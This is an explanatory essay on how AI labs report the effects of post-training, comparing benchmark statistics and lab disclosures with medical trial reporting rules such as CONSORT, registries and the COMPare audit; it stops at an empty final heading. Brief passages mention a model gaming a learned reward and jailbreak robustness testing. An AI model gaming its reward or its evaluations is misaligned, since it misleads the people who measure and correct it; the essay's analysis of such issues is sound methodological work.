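# Reporting Standards for AI Labs' Claims about the Effects of Post-Training

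## What a claim about post-training says and what it takes to check it

Post-training turns a raw language model into a product. It covers everything a company does to the model's weights between pre-training and release. In pre-training, the model learns from large text collections to predict the next word or word fragment. The resulting base model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant, because it may respond to a question with a list of further questions. AI labs often publish claims about the effects of post-training, for instance that it raised a mathematics score, made the model refuse more dangerous requests, or damaged an ability that the base model had. Outsiders seldom have the base model or the training data, so how far they can check such a claim depends mostly on what the lab discloses. Reporting standards are rules about what labs should disclose.

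### The stages of post-training

The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts current methods into the two families in its title. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the lab collects example answers and the model learns to imitate them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

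The scores can come from two places. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and the lab trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. The language model then trains against the reward model's scores. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) puts a program in the reward model's place: it compares a final answer with the known solution, or runs the model's code against a set of tests. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes this as removing a component that a model could game. In the notation of *DéjàQ* (2026), RLVR maximises the average of

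$$r(x,y) - \beta \, D_{KL}$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y* the model's answer, and *r* equals 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 if it fails. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually the one at which reinforcement learning began, and β sets its size.

The first term is almost a benchmark score, since many benchmarks also report the share of answers that pass an automatic check. It is therefore no surprise when scores on mathematics questions rise after RLVR on such questions. It is harder to know whether the gain carries over to other tasks, and what the model got worse at.

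Labs usually run SFT and then reinforcement learning, often in several rounds, and save checkpoints (copies of the weights) along the way. "Before post-training" can therefore mean the base model, the checkpoint after SFT, or, loosely, last year's product. Readers need to know which one the lab used as the comparator, the model against which it measured the improvement.

### Where labs make the claims

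Labs make these claims in technical reports, system cards and launch posts. An early example, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), credits post-training in its abstract with better factuality and adherence to desired behavior. The report later names RLHF as the method, but OpenAI declines to give details of how it trained the model or built the dataset, citing competition and safety.

System cards, the reports on tests, risks and safeguards that labs publish with a new model, are now much longer but give hardly more detail on this point. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. Its account of training has one sentence on post-training, which states the aim of making the model an assistant whose behavior fits the values in Claude's constitution, a document that Anthropic publishes. The card for version 5.2 came out two months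 later. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed it in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and found no meaningful differences between its training summary and those in earlier editions.

Launch posts are shorter and written to sell. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported improvements "in areas like coding, reasoning, and vision". In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI promised better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. Neither claim is specifically about post-training, though a reader could easily think it is.

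### Three claims that run together

A statement that a model has improved may contain a score claim (the released model scores X), a comparison claim (it beats the previous model) or a causal claim (post-training caused the improvement). OpenAI's September 2026 launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, contains elements of all three within a few paragraphs. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, it reports 72.6% for Astra and 65.7% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also credits the new model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment".

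To check a claim about a score, a reader needs to know the test and its settings: the prompts, tools, token limits and answer parsing. Changing any of these settings can change the score even if the model stays the same. Labs sometimes get them wrong. According to the change log of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI revised Astra's results on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, 19 days after publication because it had misconfigured the evaluation.

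A claim that compares two models requires all of this for both, plus certainty about which version of the older model was tested. OpenAI warns in the same card that its figures for earlier models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the values it published at launch, so the "GPT-5.6 Sol" in a table may differ slightly from the model customers first used.

Only the causal claim needs a comparison of the same model before and after the training in question, with no other changes in between. Comparing Astra with Sol does not meet this requirement. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act, states that Astra is not a modification or fine-tune of a prior model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) attributes Astra's better alignment to changes ranging from the make-up of the pre-training data to the grading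 of answers in reinforcement learning. The two models therefore differ in both pre-training and post-training, so the gap between their scores cannot be attributed to either phase alone.

The system card makes a more careful causal claim. Astra refused a high share of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training), and OpenAI writes that it believes this reflects its robustness training. In partial support, it reports that half of the test prompts came from an attacking model it had not used to generate training data. This is decent evidence that the robustness extends beyond the attacks in training. It doesn't show how Astra would have scored without the robustness training, and the causal claim depends on that comparison.

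Labs could usually run the missing comparison between a model before and after post-training, because the earlier checkpoints exist, at least for a time. Anthropic notes that it takes "snapshots" of a model at various points in training, and that its results come from the final snapshots unless it specifies otherwise. In 2023, OpenAI published some exam results for both the base and RLHF versions of GPT-4.

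### Four levels of checking

What an outsider can verify depends on what the lab hands over. Four levels cover most cases:

1. Reading the report only. A reader can see whether the lab names the comparator, the settings and the number of questions, and can work out a rough margin of error. The rest is trust.
2. Recomputing from item-level results, meaning a record of how each model did on each question. The reader can redo the averages, see which questions changed, and leave out faulty ones. The lab's word still stands behind the claim that it ran the test as described.
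3. Rerunning the tests on the released model, through its weights or through paid access. This checks a score claim directly. It also checks a comparison claim, for as long as the lab keeps the older model available.
4. Rerunning the tests on both checkpoints, before and after the training in question. This is the only way for an outsider to test a causal claim without relying on the lab's own measurements.

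Level 2 is the easiest step up from plain reading, but labs rarely make it possible. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), a position paper, lists the question, the test conditions, the model's response, and the scores as the contents of a useful record. Every benchmark run produces this material, but evaluators routinely discard it once they have the average. The paper's archive, OpenEval, holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models, so the format works at scale.

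File size is also no obstacle to releasing per-question outputs, since those for a benchmark of a few thousand questions would take up a few megabytes. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026), a study of how test configuration affects leaderboards, comes with 48 files of per-question records, from which an ordinary processor can regenerate every number in the paper in about ten seconds. The closest thing to a count of how often developers release such files comes from research on model compression, where claims also compare one model before and after a change. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) audited 16 sources claiming that a compressed model, a smaller or cheaper version of an existing one, performs as well as the original. None of the 16 had released per-question outputs for the tasks its claim was about, although three had released outputs for other tests.

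### How large a gain has to be

Suppose a lab tests a model on 500 questions before and after a round of post-training, and the score rises from 80% to 83%. The benchmark delta, the difference between the two scores, is 3 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the 500 questions as a random draw from a much larger pool of questions that the test could have contained. The standard error measures how far the delta would typically move with another draw. By convention, a delta is statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors.

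If all the reader has is the two averages and the number of questions *n*, the natural formula is the unpaired one, which treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions:

$$SE_{unpaired} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

If a model's accuracy is 0.80 before post-training and 0.83 after, each measured on 500 test items, the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points. The 95% interval for the gain runs from roughly −1.8 to +7.8 points, so the gain could be noise.

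But both checkpoints answered the same questions, and a question that is hard for one is mostly hard for the other. The paired formula uses this. Give each question a +1 if the model went from wrong to right, a −1 if it went from right to wrong, and a 0 if nothing changed. The standard error is then the standard deviation of these differences divided by the square root of *n*. With *b* questions improved and *c* worsened, that comes to

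$$SE_{paired} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{b+c}{n} - \left(\frac{b-c}{n}\right)^2\right]}$$

If 25 answers on a 500-question test improved and 10 worsened, the net gain is 15 questions, or 3 percentage points. The paired standard error is about 1.2 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 5.3 points and excludes zero.

If 60 answers improve and 45 worsen instead, the averages are still 80% and 83%, but the paired error is 2.0 points and the gain is again within the range of chance. Those two averages fit any paired error from about 0.8 points (15 questions improved, none worsened) to about 2.7 (100 improved, 85 worsened), so a reader can't tell from them which case occurred. The reader needs the item-level results or, failing those, the correlation between the two sets of scores, which Miller urges labs to report alongside the difference in averages. In the earlier case,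 where 25 answers improved and 10 worsened, the correlation is about 0.77. A reader could calculate the paired error from that figure, but would have to take the figure on trust.

Readers who have only the average scores can still estimate the paired error. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many tests the paired error of a difference is close to the ordinary error of a single model's score. Here that would be 1.8 points, so the 3-point gain would fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. This estimate is likely cautious, because two checkpoints of one model are probably more alike than a typical pair of models.

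Wang also gives a real example of the same size as the invented one, comparing two training runs from the same checkpoint on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. An unpaired analysis did not detect a difference between the runs. A paired analysis put the difference at 1.7 standard errors, which rose to 3.5 when Wang averaged each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints.

The standard error can also come out too small when a test asks several questions about the same passage, because a model that misreads the passage will miss them together. For DROP, a reading test built this way, Miller found that allowing for the grouping tripled the standard error of a score, from 0.44 to 1.34. A lab that reports several stages (base, SFT, RLHF) needs a statistical test that can compare more than two models, and *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared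 Evaluation* (2026) provides one that reduces to Miller's paired test when there are only two.

### What the standard error leaves out

The standard error includes variation from the choice of questions. If each checkpoint answered each question once, it also includes variation between attempts, since a model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Wang finds that variation between attempts is typically the larger source in paired comparisons, so asking each question several times can reduce the standard error substantially.

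A significant paired delta supports the statement that one checkpoint is better than another, but it does not cover what a second training run would have produced. Post-training involves chance, for example in the order of the data and in the answers the model samples during reinforcement learning, so repeating the procedure with a different random seed gives a somewhat different model. Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed. On one question-answering test, more of the pairs differed significantly than chance in the questions and answers would explain; on another test, fewer did. A claim about the method, such as "Our method raises the score by 3 points", therefore needs repeated runs. Academic work can sometimes include them. *Dr. Post-Training* (2026), which tests a way of selecting training data under SFT, RLHF and RLVR, averages its results over five seeds unless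 otherwise stated. Requiring five full runs of a frontier model would be asking a lot.

The standard error also doesn't detect contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in the training data. Contamination can be deliberate or accidental, and *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* points out that it stays hidden unless developers report it. OpenAI reported some for GPT-4. The model had seen a minority of the exam problems in training, so OpenAI also scored each exam without them and published the lower of the two scores. It dropped BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks, after finding that parts of it had accidentally been included in the training set.

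The effect of leaked test questions on a claim about post-training depends on which training data contained them. Leaks in the pre-training data may inflate both checkpoints' scores, while leaks in the post-training data affect only the later checkpoint, so the whole delta may come from memorization. Such a delta will also look unusually reliable, because leaked questions change from wrong to right and few change back, which keeps the paired error small. Rerunning both checkpoints on the same questions would reproduce it. The remedy is to test both checkpoints on new questions, or for the lab to list the questions that overlapped so that readers with item-level results can exclude them.

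## Medical trials: checklists, registries and the COMPare audit

A standard error describes one benchmark delta and takes no account of others that the lab computed and left out. Suppose a round of post-training has no effect at all, and the lab tests the model before and after on 20 unrelated benchmarks. Each benchmark has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant gain by luck. The chance that at least one of them does is

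$$1 - 0.975^{20} \approx 0.40$$

The lab could publish that one gain with a correct error bar, and readers would have no way to spot the problem. Medical researchers call this selective outcome reporting, or choosing which measured results to publish after seeing them. Drug trials are prone to it because they measure many things at once (deaths, blood pressure, days in hospital, side effects) and because the sponsor often has a financial stake in the result. Since the 1990s, medicine has introduced checklists and public registries to prevent it. Researchers have also counted how often trial reports still depart from their plans, which provides evidence of what disclosure rules achieve in practice.

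### What a trial report has to contain

A randomised trial assigns participants by chance to a treatment or a comparator, such as a placebo or usual care. The main checklist for reporting such trials is CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), which dates from 1996. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current version, which has 30 items and a flow diagram. CONSORT covers how to report a trial, not how to run one, and it is not meant to be used as a quality score.

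Authors have to list the trial's secondary outcomes and its primary outcome, the one they considered most important when they planned the trial. A companion paper from the same group, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (2025), shows that an outcome needs a more exact definition than "depression". One example specifies the total score on a named rating scale, the change in each participant's score since the start, the share of participants whose score fell by at least half, and a date eight weeks after randomisation. The trial in the example also takes measurements at two, four and six weeks. If the researchers could see the results before choosing one of the four dates and either the average change or the share who improved, they would have eight results to choose from on a single scale.

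Researchers may change an outcome after a trial has started if they report the change and the reason. In one trial that the CONSORT group quotes, the primary outcome was death from any cause. Fewer participants died than the planners had expected, so the trial would have been too small to detect a difference. The steering committee added a second primary outcome, which combined deaths with hospital admissions for cardiovascular disease. The monitoring board had noticed the problem in a masked analysis. This matters because people who can't see which group is ahead can't pick the outcome that favours the treatment.

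For each group, a trial report should state how many participants were assigned to it, how many received the intended treatment and how many were included in the main analysis, with reasons for any losses. Otherwise a treatment could look good because the people it made ill had dropped out. The report should also describe the treatment and the comparator in enough detail for someone else to repeat them. "Usual care" is too vague, since it varies between hospitals and can change during a trial.

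Two checklist items cover harms. Under the first, authors explain how they defined and looked for harms, and under the second, they report all harms or unintended events in each group. The method matters because researchers who ask every participant about nausea will find more of it than those who wait for complaints. Harms have been poorly reported. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 184 drug trials from 2015 and 2016 in four prominent journals. In that review, 28% of the reports gave no details of how the researchers had collected data on harms, and 89% left out who had decided whether the drug had caused the harm.

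The 2025 version has a new section on open science. Authors must tell readers where to find the protocol (the full plan of the trial) and the statistical analysis plan, and where and how to get individual participants' data, with names removed. But authors can meet the data requirement just by inviting readers to send requests to the corresponding author, and for most trials no data is shared. During the covid-19 pandemic, many authors said they would share their data and then didn't.

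### How a trial registry works

A registry is a public database with dated entries. Before the first participant enrols, the researchers enter what they are testing, on whom, and with which primary and secondary outcomes. The registry issues an identification number, which goes into the published report. Researchers can amend their entry, but ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry, keeps the old versions. A reader can therefore compare the primary outcome listed when the trial began with the one in the paper. The registry also lists trials whose results are never made public.

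Much of the pressure to register trials came from journals. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its members would consider for publication only trials registered before enrolling anyone, and registrations rose substantially. Since 2007, US law has required registration for trials of drugs and devices that the Food and Drug Administration regulates.

Many researchers still register trials late or not at all. *Registration of published randomized trials* (Trinquart, Dunn and Bourgeois, 2018) pooled 40 studies covering 8,773 published trials and estimated that 53% had been registered. From the 24 studies with data on timing, it estimated that 20% had been registered prospectively, meaning at about the time enrolment began or earlier. The share of published trials that were registered rose from 25% in 2005 to 52% in 2015, and the search for studies ended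 in 2017, so today's figures may well be better. A late entry still shows that the trial took place, but it is very weak evidence of what the researchers had planned, because they may have written it after seeing the results.

### How often reports depart from the plan

Ethics committees and funders keep trial protocols on file, so researchers with access can compare them with the published papers. Dwan, Altman and colleagues (2008) collected the studies that had done this in *Systematic Review of the Empirical Evidence of Study Publication Bias*. Their best-known figure is that 40 to 62% of trials changed, added or dropped at least one primary outcome. The range comes from two of those studies, which found major discrepancies in 19 of 48 government-funded Canadian trials and 51 of 82 Danish trials. None of the Canadian papers mentioned an amendment to the protocol.

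The review suggests that the changes were related to the results, which makes them more harmful. Statistically significant outcomes had 2.2 to 4.7 times the odds of non-significant ones of being reported in full. At an odds ratio of 2.4, the figure for benefits in the Danish trials, a significant outcome would have about a 71% chance of full reporting if a non-significant one had a 50% chance. The two ends of the range are less certain than the middle. The 2.2 comes from an Australian study and is not statistically significant (its 95% interval runs from 0.9 to 5.3), while the 4.7 applies only to harms in the Danish trials and has an interval from 1.8 to 12.

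The papers also reported harms incompletely more often than benefits. The Danish papers gave incomplete results for 65% of harm outcomes per trial and 50% of benefit outcomes. In the Canadian papers, the figures were 59% and 31%.

Dwan, Gamble and colleagues (2013) updated the review with four more studies. All four examined whether trials were published, so the figures on outcomes stayed the same. Those figures describe trials from the 1990s, before journals made registration a condition of publication.

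Chen, Li and colleagues (2019) made a larger comparison for the period after that, in *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome*. They drew a random sample of trial reports from 2011 to 2015 and kept the 389 trials that had registered a clear primary outcome before finishing. In 130 of them (33.4%), the paper and the registry differed on a primary outcome. Most often the registered outcome was missing from the paper or no longer labelled "primary" (66 trials). Researchers introduced a new outcome in 40 trials and changed the date of measurement in 17.

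Chen and colleagues then asked whether trials with a changed outcome reported better results. They measured each result as an odds ratio between treatment and control, where a lower number means the treatment did better. On average, the odds ratios in trials with a changed outcome were 0.84 times those in the other trials, which the paper describes as a 16% larger effect. If the other trials had averaged 0.80, those with a changed outcome would have averaged about 0.67. The gap remained after adjusting for differences in design, funding and risk of bias.

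However, the result depends heavily on a minority of the trials. When Chen and colleagues left out the 74 trials with more than two groups, the ratio rose to 0.96, with an interval from 0.83 to 1.11, so there may be no difference among two-group trials. One plausible explanation is that researchers have more results to choose from when a trial compares several doses with a placebo, but they did not test this. There is strong evidence that many authors change their primary outcomes, but how much this inflates the reported effects is much less settled.

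### Large heart trials before and after 2000

If researchers had been picking their best outcomes, requiring them to declare outcomes in advance should have led to fewer successful trials. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) found such a drop in 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onward. A fall this large would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.0005).

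All 25 later trials had registered on ClinicalTrials.gov before publication, and none of the earlier ones had. Registration may have stopped researchers from choosing which outcome to emphasize after seeing the results. In support of this, 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. Without a declared primary outcome, researchers might have presented those benefits as the main finding, and the reported success rate might have stayed close to its pre-2000 level.

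All of the later trials in the sample were registered and none of the earlier ones were, so the effect of registration can't be separated from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin discuss several other possible explanations. Ordinary heart care improved, which left new treatments less room to add anything. The NHLBI was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out a switch to tougher comparators, since 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo.

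The paper's own list of trials gives a further reason for caution. Twelve of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before 1997, the year of the law that created ClinicalTrials.gov. Most of these probably registered after they had begun enrolling people. Registering before publication may still have constrained the researchers, but less than registering before the trial began would have.

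### The COMPare audit

In autumn 2015 a team at Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine tried to correct misreported trial outcomes as the papers came out. It checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019, *COMPare*). All five were among the 585 journals then on CONSORT's public list of endorsers.

For each of the 67 trials, a researcher looked for a protocol or, failing that, a registry entry dated before the trial began. The researcher listed the planned outcomes, searched the paper and its appendices for them, and noted any outcome that was not in the plan. A second researcher checked the work and a senior clinician repeated it. Each trial took between one and seven hours to assess. The team leniently counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the paper openly declared the change, and did not judge the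 reason for it.

Even so, the papers correctly reported only 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also contained 365 undeclared new outcomes, an average of 5.4 per trial. Authors declared only about one in seven of the outcomes they added.

| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correct | Secondary outcomes correct | Undeclared new outcomes per trial | Letters sent | Letters published |
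|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 31% | 6.4 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 72% | 8.3 | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 70% | 4.1 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 65% | 8.0 | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 47% | 2.9 | 20 | 0 |
| All | 67 | 76% | 55% | 5.4 | 58 | 23 |

The number of new outcomes depends on a strict counting rule: following CONSORT, the team treated each measurement date as a separate outcome. In one *BMJ* trial, depression and anxiety scores at a series of follow-up visits accounted for 21 of the 25 undeclared outcomes in the journal's three trials. Readers who find this rule excessive can give more weight to the primary outcomes, which are less open to dispute. COMPare also did not measure whether the changes made treatments look better, so it is evidence of poor reporting but not of how much bias resulted.

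For each of the 58 trials with discrepancies, the team sent the journal a short correction letter. They kept the letters factual and did not comment on motives. The journals published 23 of the letters (40%).

### The replies from editors and trialists

The *New England Journal* rejected every letter. Its editors wrote that "we do not, and never have, required authors to comply with CONSORT", even though the journal was on the list. They added that there was no space for all secondary outcomes, and that any interested reader could compare the paper with the protocol and the registry. The lack of space is hard to reconcile with the average of 5.4 unplanned outcomes reported per trial. Asking readers to check for themselves is fair in principle, but checking one paper can take up to seven hours, and few readers have that much time.

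*JAMA*'s editors also rejected every letter, saying the letters were repetitive and lacked detail. The team named each misreported outcome in its later letters, but *JAMA* published none of those either. Its editors considered errors in registry entries the responsibility of the people who run the registries. *The Lancet* published most of the team's letters, after an average of 150 days, but its editors never said whether the outcomes were correct. The *BMJ* posted both of its letters online and formally corrected one of the two trials.

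The editors of *Annals of Internal Medicine* gave the fullest defence. They argued that planned outcomes can turn out to be poor or wrong, and that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship". That is true, and CONSORT allows authors to change an outcome if they report the change. But in the five *Annals* trials, authors had declared only 6% of their new outcomes.

The same editors preferred protocols to registry entries, which they thought were often vague or out of date. But no pre-trial protocol was publicly available for any of the five trials. One paper stated that the protocol was available on request, but when COMPare's researchers asked for it, the drug company Gilead Sciences replied that it was confidential. *Annals* corrected the statement. In April 2016 the journal began requiring protocols to be published alongside all future trials. It told journalists that it had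 planned this change before the dispute.

This account comes from COMPare, whose team was judging replies to its own criticism. However, the team published its data sheets and the correspondence online for anyone to check. Feedback from trialists revealed two coding errors among 756 discrepancies. The *New England Journal* gave reporters a list of six supposed errors concerning one trial, and Goldacre and colleagues reject all six. They write that in one case the editors confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after treatment ended.

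In a companion paper, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analysed the trial researchers' replies. Twenty teams replied, and nearly all of them made statements that the COMPare team considered wrong or problematic. Some asked readers to trust that they had not meant to manipulate anything. Others cited an unpublished protocol whose outcomes differed from those in the registry, which defeats the purpose of recording outcomes publicly.

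The PATHWAY-2 researchers, who tested drugs for high blood pressure, replied to COMPare that they had fixed their analysis plan before anyone saw which patients had received which drug. COMPare answered that CONSORT requires authors to declare any change made after the trial begins. COMPare is right about the rule, but fixing the plan before unblinding does prevent the worst abuse, which is choosing an outcome because it came out well. Both deadlines, the start of the trial and the unblinding, have some value, and readers need to know which one the researchers met.

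### Whether endorsing a checklist improves reports

COMPare shows that a journal can endorse CONSORT and do little to enforce it. The audit had no comparison group of journals that don't endorse CONSORT, so it cannot show whether endorsement helps. On that question, Hopewell and colleagues cite a Cochrane review of 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials, which found that reports in endorsing journals were more complete on 25 of 27 checklist items. But those journals may already have had better editors and more careful authors, and Hopewell and colleagues accept that such data cannot prove that endorsement caused the difference.

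Making an item compulsory appears to have more effect. Since 2014 the *BMJ* has required authors to state whether patients helped to plan or run the study, and its sister journals followed from 2018. In a 2023 study of these journals, about 80% of trial reports had a section on patient involvement. Hopewell and colleagues put the share that mention it at 0 to 5% in journals without such a rule. The comparison is rough, and a short statement on patient involvement is much easier for authors to make than an admission that they changed the primary outcome. But the pattern fits the history of trial registration, which also rose after journals began to reject unregistered trials.

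### From trials to post-training

Most elements of a trial report have a counterpart in a claim about post-training.

| Element | What a trial report should give | Counterpart in post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | What participants received, in enough detail to repeat it | The stage of training in question: its method, data, source of reward and length |
| Control | What the comparison group received | The same model's checkpoint from just before that stage, under the same test settings |
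| Outcome | The planned measure, the method of summary and the date of measurement | A named benchmark, its scoring rule and test settings, and the checkpoint that took the test |
| Harm | How the researchers looked for harms, and all harms in each group | Scores and behaviors that got worse, such as calibration, and the tests that looked for them |
| Protocol | Where to find the dated plan, with later changes and reasons | A dated list of tests and comparisons from before the results were known |
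| Dropout | Losses and exclusions in each group, with reasons | Questions left out, runs that crashed or timed out, answers that the software could not parse, abandoned training runs |

Patients often recover or decline without treatment, so a medical trial needs a separate control group and random assignment to make the groups alike. A stored checkpoint does not change by itself, so a lab can test the same model before and after post-training, and CONSORT's items on random assignment have little use here. Blinding is still useful when people or other models grade the answers, since a grader who knows which version is new may favour it. Privacy is a serious obstacle to sharing patients' records, but it is seldom a reason to withhold a model's answers to benchmark questions.

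The analogy is weaker for sample size. Drug trials treat hundreds of people because responses differ, whereas a frontier lab usually carries out its final post-training run once. The trained model corresponds to a single patient, although the paired formula for the standard error treats the test questions as the participants. Putting 500 questions to that model is like taking 500 blood samples from one patient, which would show precisely how this patient responded but give little idea of how the next one would. One run is therefore too few to support a claim about the training method.

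Labs also change the treatment while they give it. During post-training, they watch the scores, adjust the data or the reward, and return to earlier checkpoints. A drug trial has an obvious deadline for registration, the day the first participant enrols, but post-training has no such day. By the time the recipe is final, the team has probably seen results on many of the benchmarks it will publish. Medicine's nearest equivalent is the adaptive trial, in which researchers may change the sample size or the number of treatment groups according to a plan made in advance. Some post-training decisions could follow such rules, but many are responses to surprises. A lab could more easily meet the kind of deadline the PATHWAY-2 researchers described, by dating its plan before the final round of tests. That plan would omit the choices made along the way, so the abandoned runs belong under dropout.

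A lab can also train directly for the outcome, for instance by using RLVR on questions like the benchmark's, whereas drug developers can't tailor a molecule to the wording of a depression questionnaire. Naming the benchmark in advance would stop a lab from choosing among results, but not from training for the test.

Labs publish their own reports, so no editor can reject them. The company that trained the model usually also picks the tests, runs many of them and writes up the results. Drug companies are often in a similar position. Hopewell and colleagues cite a survey of 200 fully industry-funded trials, in which the funder helped design 87% and helped analyse the data in 73%. They also cite an estimate that trials at high risk of funder influence exaggerate effects by 12% (interval 3% to 19%). Medicine's partial remedy is a dated public plan for each trial, which COMPare's researchers needed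 for their checks. AI also has reporting checklists, but anyone who tried to repeat the COMPare audit on system cards would rarely find an earlier plan to compare them with.

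## GPT-4's calibration plot

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 shows that post-training made the model's calibration worse, a kind of result that labs have little reason to publish. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, and the report plots it before and after post-training. The base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, but OpenAI writes that "the post-training hurts calibration significantly". Researchers still cite the two plots as evidence that post-training makes language models overconfident.

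### What the plots show

Both plots use questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects and has four options, A to D, per question. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or word fragment), so the probabilities it gives to the four letters can serve as its confidence in the four options. OpenAI sorted these probabilities into bins and plotted how often the options in each bin were right. If a model is well calibrated, options with a probability of about 0.7 are right about 70% of the time, and the points lie on a diagonal line.

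Each plot also includes a summary number, the expected calibration error (ECE). It is 0.007 for the model labelled "pre-train" and about ten times higher, 0.074, for the one labelled "ppo". PPO (proximal policy optimization) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that labs often use for RLHF.

### How expected calibration error works

To calculate ECE, researchers divide *N* predictions into *M* bins by confidence. In each bin they take the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, and then they average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

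$$ECE = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\,acc(B_m) - conf(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

Suppose a model gives 600 answers with 0.9 confidence, of which 80% are right, and 400 with 0.6 confidence, of which 58% are right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.068, close to GPT-4's figure after post-training.

The ECE depends on the choice of bins. If 75% of the 400 less confident answers were right instead of 58%, the model would be underconfident on those answers and overconfident on the other 600. With a separate bin for each group, the ECE would be 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.12. With all 1,000 answers in one bin, the mean confidence and the accuracy would both be 0.78, and the ECE would be zero. Narrow bins can instead inflate the ECE, because chance alone produces a gap between confidence and accuracy when a bin holds few answers. A perfectly calibrated model with 100 answers per bin, all at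 a confidence of about 0.8, would have an ECE of roughly 0.03.

Researchers also set the bins in different ways. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses ten bins of equal width, while *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) uses ten bins with equal numbers of predictions. OpenAI doesn't state how it set the bins in GPT-4's plot.

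The ECE also depends on whether it is calculated over all four options or only the one the model chose. If a model always gives its top option 0.7 and the other three 0.1 each, and the top option is right 60% of the time, the ECE over the chosen options alone is 0.10. Over all four, a quarter of the predictions have a gap of 0.10 between confidence and accuracy. The other three-quarters have a confidence of 0.1 and are right 13.3% of the time, a gap of 0.033. The same answers therefore give an ECE of 0.05, half the first figure.

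OpenAI's caption refers to the model's confidence in each of the four options, which suggests that the printed figures cover all four. The caption isn't conclusive, because Kadavath and colleagues drew their charts from all the options but calculated ECE from only the most likely one. If the 0.074 covers all four options, the figure for GPT-4's chosen answers could be about twice as high.

A low ECE also doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence is useful. A model that gave every option a probability of 0.25 on every four-option question would have an ECE of zero over the options. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) contrasts ECE with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome. The Brier score is lowest only when the probabilities match the true frequencies. OpenAI doesn't give a Brier score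 for GPT-4.

### What the report leaves out

| Missing detail | What a reader can't do without it |
|---|---|
| Which part of MMLU | Repeat the test on the same questions, or check that the subset was typical |
| Number of questions | Estimate how much of the ECE is noise |
| Prompt given to each model | Separate the effect of training from the effect of a chat format |
| Temperature | Tell whether the model's probabilities were used as they came or flattened or sharpened first |
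| A result for the checkpoint after SFT | Attribute the damage to SFT or to reinforcement learning |
| Margin of error | Judge how precise the two figures are |
| Bin rule and options counted | Compare the figures with those from other studies |

The missing margin of error is probably the least serious gap. A small sample would usually produce an ECE above 0.007 from noise alone, even with perfect calibration, so unless OpenAI was lucky, the subset must have yielded thousands of predictions. With that many, a rise to 0.074 is very unlikely to be chance. The gaps about the prompt, the temperature and the training stage are more serious, because later studies show that each can matter a great deal.

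### Whether other models show the same change

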